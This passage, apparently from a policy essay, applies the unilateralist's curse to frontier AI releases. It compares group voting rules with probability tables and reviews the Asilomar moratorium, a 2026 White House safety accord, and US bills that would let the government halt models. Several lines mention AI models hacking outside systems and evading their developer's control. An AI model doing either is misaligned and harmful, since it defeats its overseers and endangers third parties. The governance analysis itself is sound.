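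OpenAI has granted less access so far. On November 16, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a first phase.

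## Group decisions that overrule the most optimistic developer

An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but the developer still decides what to do about it. Another remedy is to give that decision to a group. The group doesn't have to persuade the most optimistic developer, as long as that developer complies.

### Complying without agreeing

Bostrom and colleagues call their remedy for the unilateralist's curse the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone who acts for the common good and could carry out or spoil an initiative alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone in that position did the same.

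One way to follow the principle is to pool data and reasoning before anyone acts. But the members of a group may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. A developer that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, for example, could not safely share it with the others for comment. People also often still disagree after hearing all the evidence and arguments.

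Developers can also address the unilateralist's curse by keeping their own beliefs about the risk but changing who decides, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Developer A could still put the risk at 10 percent but stop because the group had voted to stop. The group's members can hold a majority vote, or defer to laws and customs that already discourage acting alone. For example, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapon makers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such information and take outside advice on publishing them. If no vote is possible, each member can adopt a rule of acting only when it expects a majority would approve.

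Even letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide would remove the group's bias towards action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the tallest member, but they don't recommend this rule because hardly anyone would accept it and it wouldn't protect against that member's own mistakes.

### How the rules compare

Bostrom and colleagues plot the average payoff from several of these rules for five agents with independent errors. The table below uses the same assumptions to give the chances for a harmful initiative worth −1 and a good one worth +1. The row on expected majorities also assumes that each agent misjudges the majority's view 10 percent of the time.

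| Rule | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent trusts its own estimate | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each acts if it expects a majority to approve | 43% | 98% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each uses the best individual threshold | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All share their information and act on the joint estimate | 1% | 99% |

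A majority vote does nearly as well as full sharing, although each member contributes only a yes or a no. It works because the middle estimate determines the result. Suppose four developers value a project at −1 and a fifth values it at +10. Their average is +1.2, so a group acting on the average would go ahead, but a majority vote would reject the project four to one. Voting also reduces the effect of members' biases, provided they don't all share the same ones.

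Guessing the majority's view works much less well, because the developer that most overestimates support for the project goes ahead, which is another form of the curse. Developers that can talk to one another would do better to ask what the others think.

Simple majority voting gives equal weight to a mistaken release and a mistaken delay. If the harm could be extinction, the group might require four votes out of five to go ahead. That would cut the chance of the harmful initiative going ahead to 0.3 percent, but it would also block the good one 18 percent of the time. With only A and B, a vote would always end in a tie, so the result would depend on whether racing or pausing was the default.

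### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on the conditions under which the research should proceed. Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium as an example of a group creating its own procedure when no existing institution was suitable.

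The microbiologists reached their decisions by consensus rather than by vote. They could stop the research before agreeing on how dangerous it was, as long as they agreed on how to settle that question. The pause was to last until a planned discussion, and no single laboratory could end it sooner without breaking the agreement.

The case is encouraging, but the microbiologists had less to lose than AI companies do. They risked some months of work and perhaps the credit for a discovery. A estimates that it would give up 40 by obeying a vote to pause while B also paused. The principle of conformity is meant for people who act for the common good, so a company that also wants the profits would probably need a penalty to make it comply.

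### Who gets a vote

Limiting the vote to frontier developers would make the voters easy to identify, but it would probably bias the result toward going ahead, because many people who thought the work too dangerous never joined it. If each of five developers overestimated the value of going ahead by half a unit on average, a majority would approve the harmful initiative 17 percent of the time instead of 3 percent.

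A vote among developers alone is also open to a moral objection. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that two of the three agents able to carry out an initiative favor it, while nearly all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. They leave open whether the vote should extend to everyone affected or only to people competent to judge. Ordinary voters know less about AI than developers do, but a large electorate can make up for that. If 101 voters were each right only 60 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. Real voters take many of their opinions from the same sources, so the benefit would be smaller.

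Some parties may want to vote without being bound by the result. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four of five nations agree to obey a vote on cooling the planet, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation, since it would influence the others without giving up any freedom. Exclusion might also encourage nations to agree to obey the vote.

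The case for exclusion is even stronger with AI developers, because if A were free to ignore the result, it could vote for a pause, let B stop and then race alone. But excluding A from the vote wouldn't stop it from racing, so the group needs A to comply with the result more than it needs A's vote.

### What competition law allows

American competition law makes it easier for companies to share information than to agree on a pause. ArcaMax reports that a law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, although political objections have helped delay its long-term renewal. A June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also exempt some information sharing, but a company relying on it would have to prove it had acted in good faith. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts.

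A binding vote to delay everyone's next model would go well beyond sharing information. Competitors would be agreeing on what to sell and when, and four developers already face a lawsuit over an alleged joint slowdown. A government order would be legally safer for developers, because they would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with their rivals. The order would also bind a developer that had voted against the delay.

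### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

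The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and makes sure the company fixes any problems

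The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could become a modest way to pool information. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. A board committee could presumably press its own company to hold a model back, but the accord doesn't give the government, the auditor or the other signatories the power to stop a release. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei called it only "a start".

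Better controls would reduce each developer's mistakes but would not remove the curse. If controls halved each developer's chance of going ahead with a harmful project, from 16 to 8 percent, at least one of five developers would still go ahead 34 percent of the time.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the bills in Congress

In June, OpenAI had proposed a larger role for government. In its blueprint for a federal law, it argues that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left "to any one lab, company, or special interest group". The most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, before public release.

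Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could then go ahead. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, but Khan points out that liability can't undo a catastrophe.

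Under the blueprint, A would therefore have more information and face more public criticism, but A would still decide. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

Some bills in Congress would give the government that power. The main one in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its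 developer's control.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic disclosed in December that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations, so the bill would apparently not cover them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day in July, would allow a shutdown order only after an incident. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says a company that disobeys an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

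| Arrangement | Who outside the company could stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | The government | Proposed in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Introduced in July 2026 |
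| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating the Senate draft with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also create a duty of care, and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. By the day of the accord the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote on changes to the bill would have to wait until after the November elections.

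The Senate had its own spoiler case that day, when Senator Mark Warner asked it to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any one senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

### Rules that protect the rule-makers

Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, suggested in mid-September that OpenAI and Anthropic might be supporting caution to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. A vote among today's leading developers would be especially vulnerable to this objection, since they could use it to slow down newcomers in the name of safety.

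Public regulation can have the same effect. Khan thinks the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint could impose costs on startups trying to reach the frontier. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by reserving its most demanding outside reviews for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Companies can also influence how regulators measure danger. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measures of how much AI is improving itself, and Khan warns that whoever defines such a measure decides what counts as dangerous.

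Karpf shares the suspicion of the companies but wants more government involvement. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that banks have supervisors only because the government requires them. Without such a requirement, he thinks, the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He wrote this before the accord, but the accord's outside auditors have the same weakness. Its internal checks may not be enough either. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

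Sacks, by contrast, welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". But if he is right that the companies want to write rules for their own benefit, an accord that leaves them to police themselves is poorly suited to preventing that.

### One authority's mistakes

Giving the decision to one authority leaves one chance of error instead of many. In the five-agent model, a single decider still approves the harmful initiative 16 percent of the time and rejects the good one just as often. OpenAI's blueprint similarly favors several sources of expertise over "a single institutional gatekeeper".

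But the bills would give the government a veto over projects that a developer had already chosen to pursue. A harmful project would then go ahead only if at least one developer and the authority both misjudged it. If their errors were independent, the chance of this would be 58 percent of 16 percent, or about 9 percent. The authority would also mistakenly block the good project 16 percent of the time.

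This protection depends on the authority's independence. If political pressure made it overestimate the value of every project by one unit, it would approve the harmful one half the time, and the combined chance would rise to 29 percent. A voting panel would be safer than one official, provided its members didn't all get their information from the same developers.

### The curse between states

A national authority can overrule a company but not a foreign government. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every country follows only its own laws, the curse reappears among countries, because the country that values an initiative most is the most likely to allow it.

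National authorities would still help by reducing the number of independent decisions. In the model, if eight developers each decide alone, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one pursues the harmful initiative. If the developers were split between two countries, and one official in each country decided for all of its developers, the chance would fall to 29 percent. If a five-member panel voted in each country instead, it would fall to 6 percent. However, either government could prevent a joint pause by refusing to agree to it.

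Statements by American officials suggest this would be difficult. In September, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. Taken literally, this means that no estimate of the risk, however high, would justify an American pause while China continued. It allows for a pause in which neither country pulls ahead, but Bessent assumed China would refuse one.

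China's work on AI safety standards is only indirect evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer of a mutual pause, because officials can prepare such standards while still wanting to race. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a draft standards plan that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, released in January 2025. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and no Chinese company joined the September endorsements of a slower pace.

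*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* also suggests that China's emergency planning include capability thresholds like those in leading companies' safety frameworks. If Chinese and American developers used the same tests, their governments could use the same trigger for emergency measures, though each would still need a way to check the other's results.
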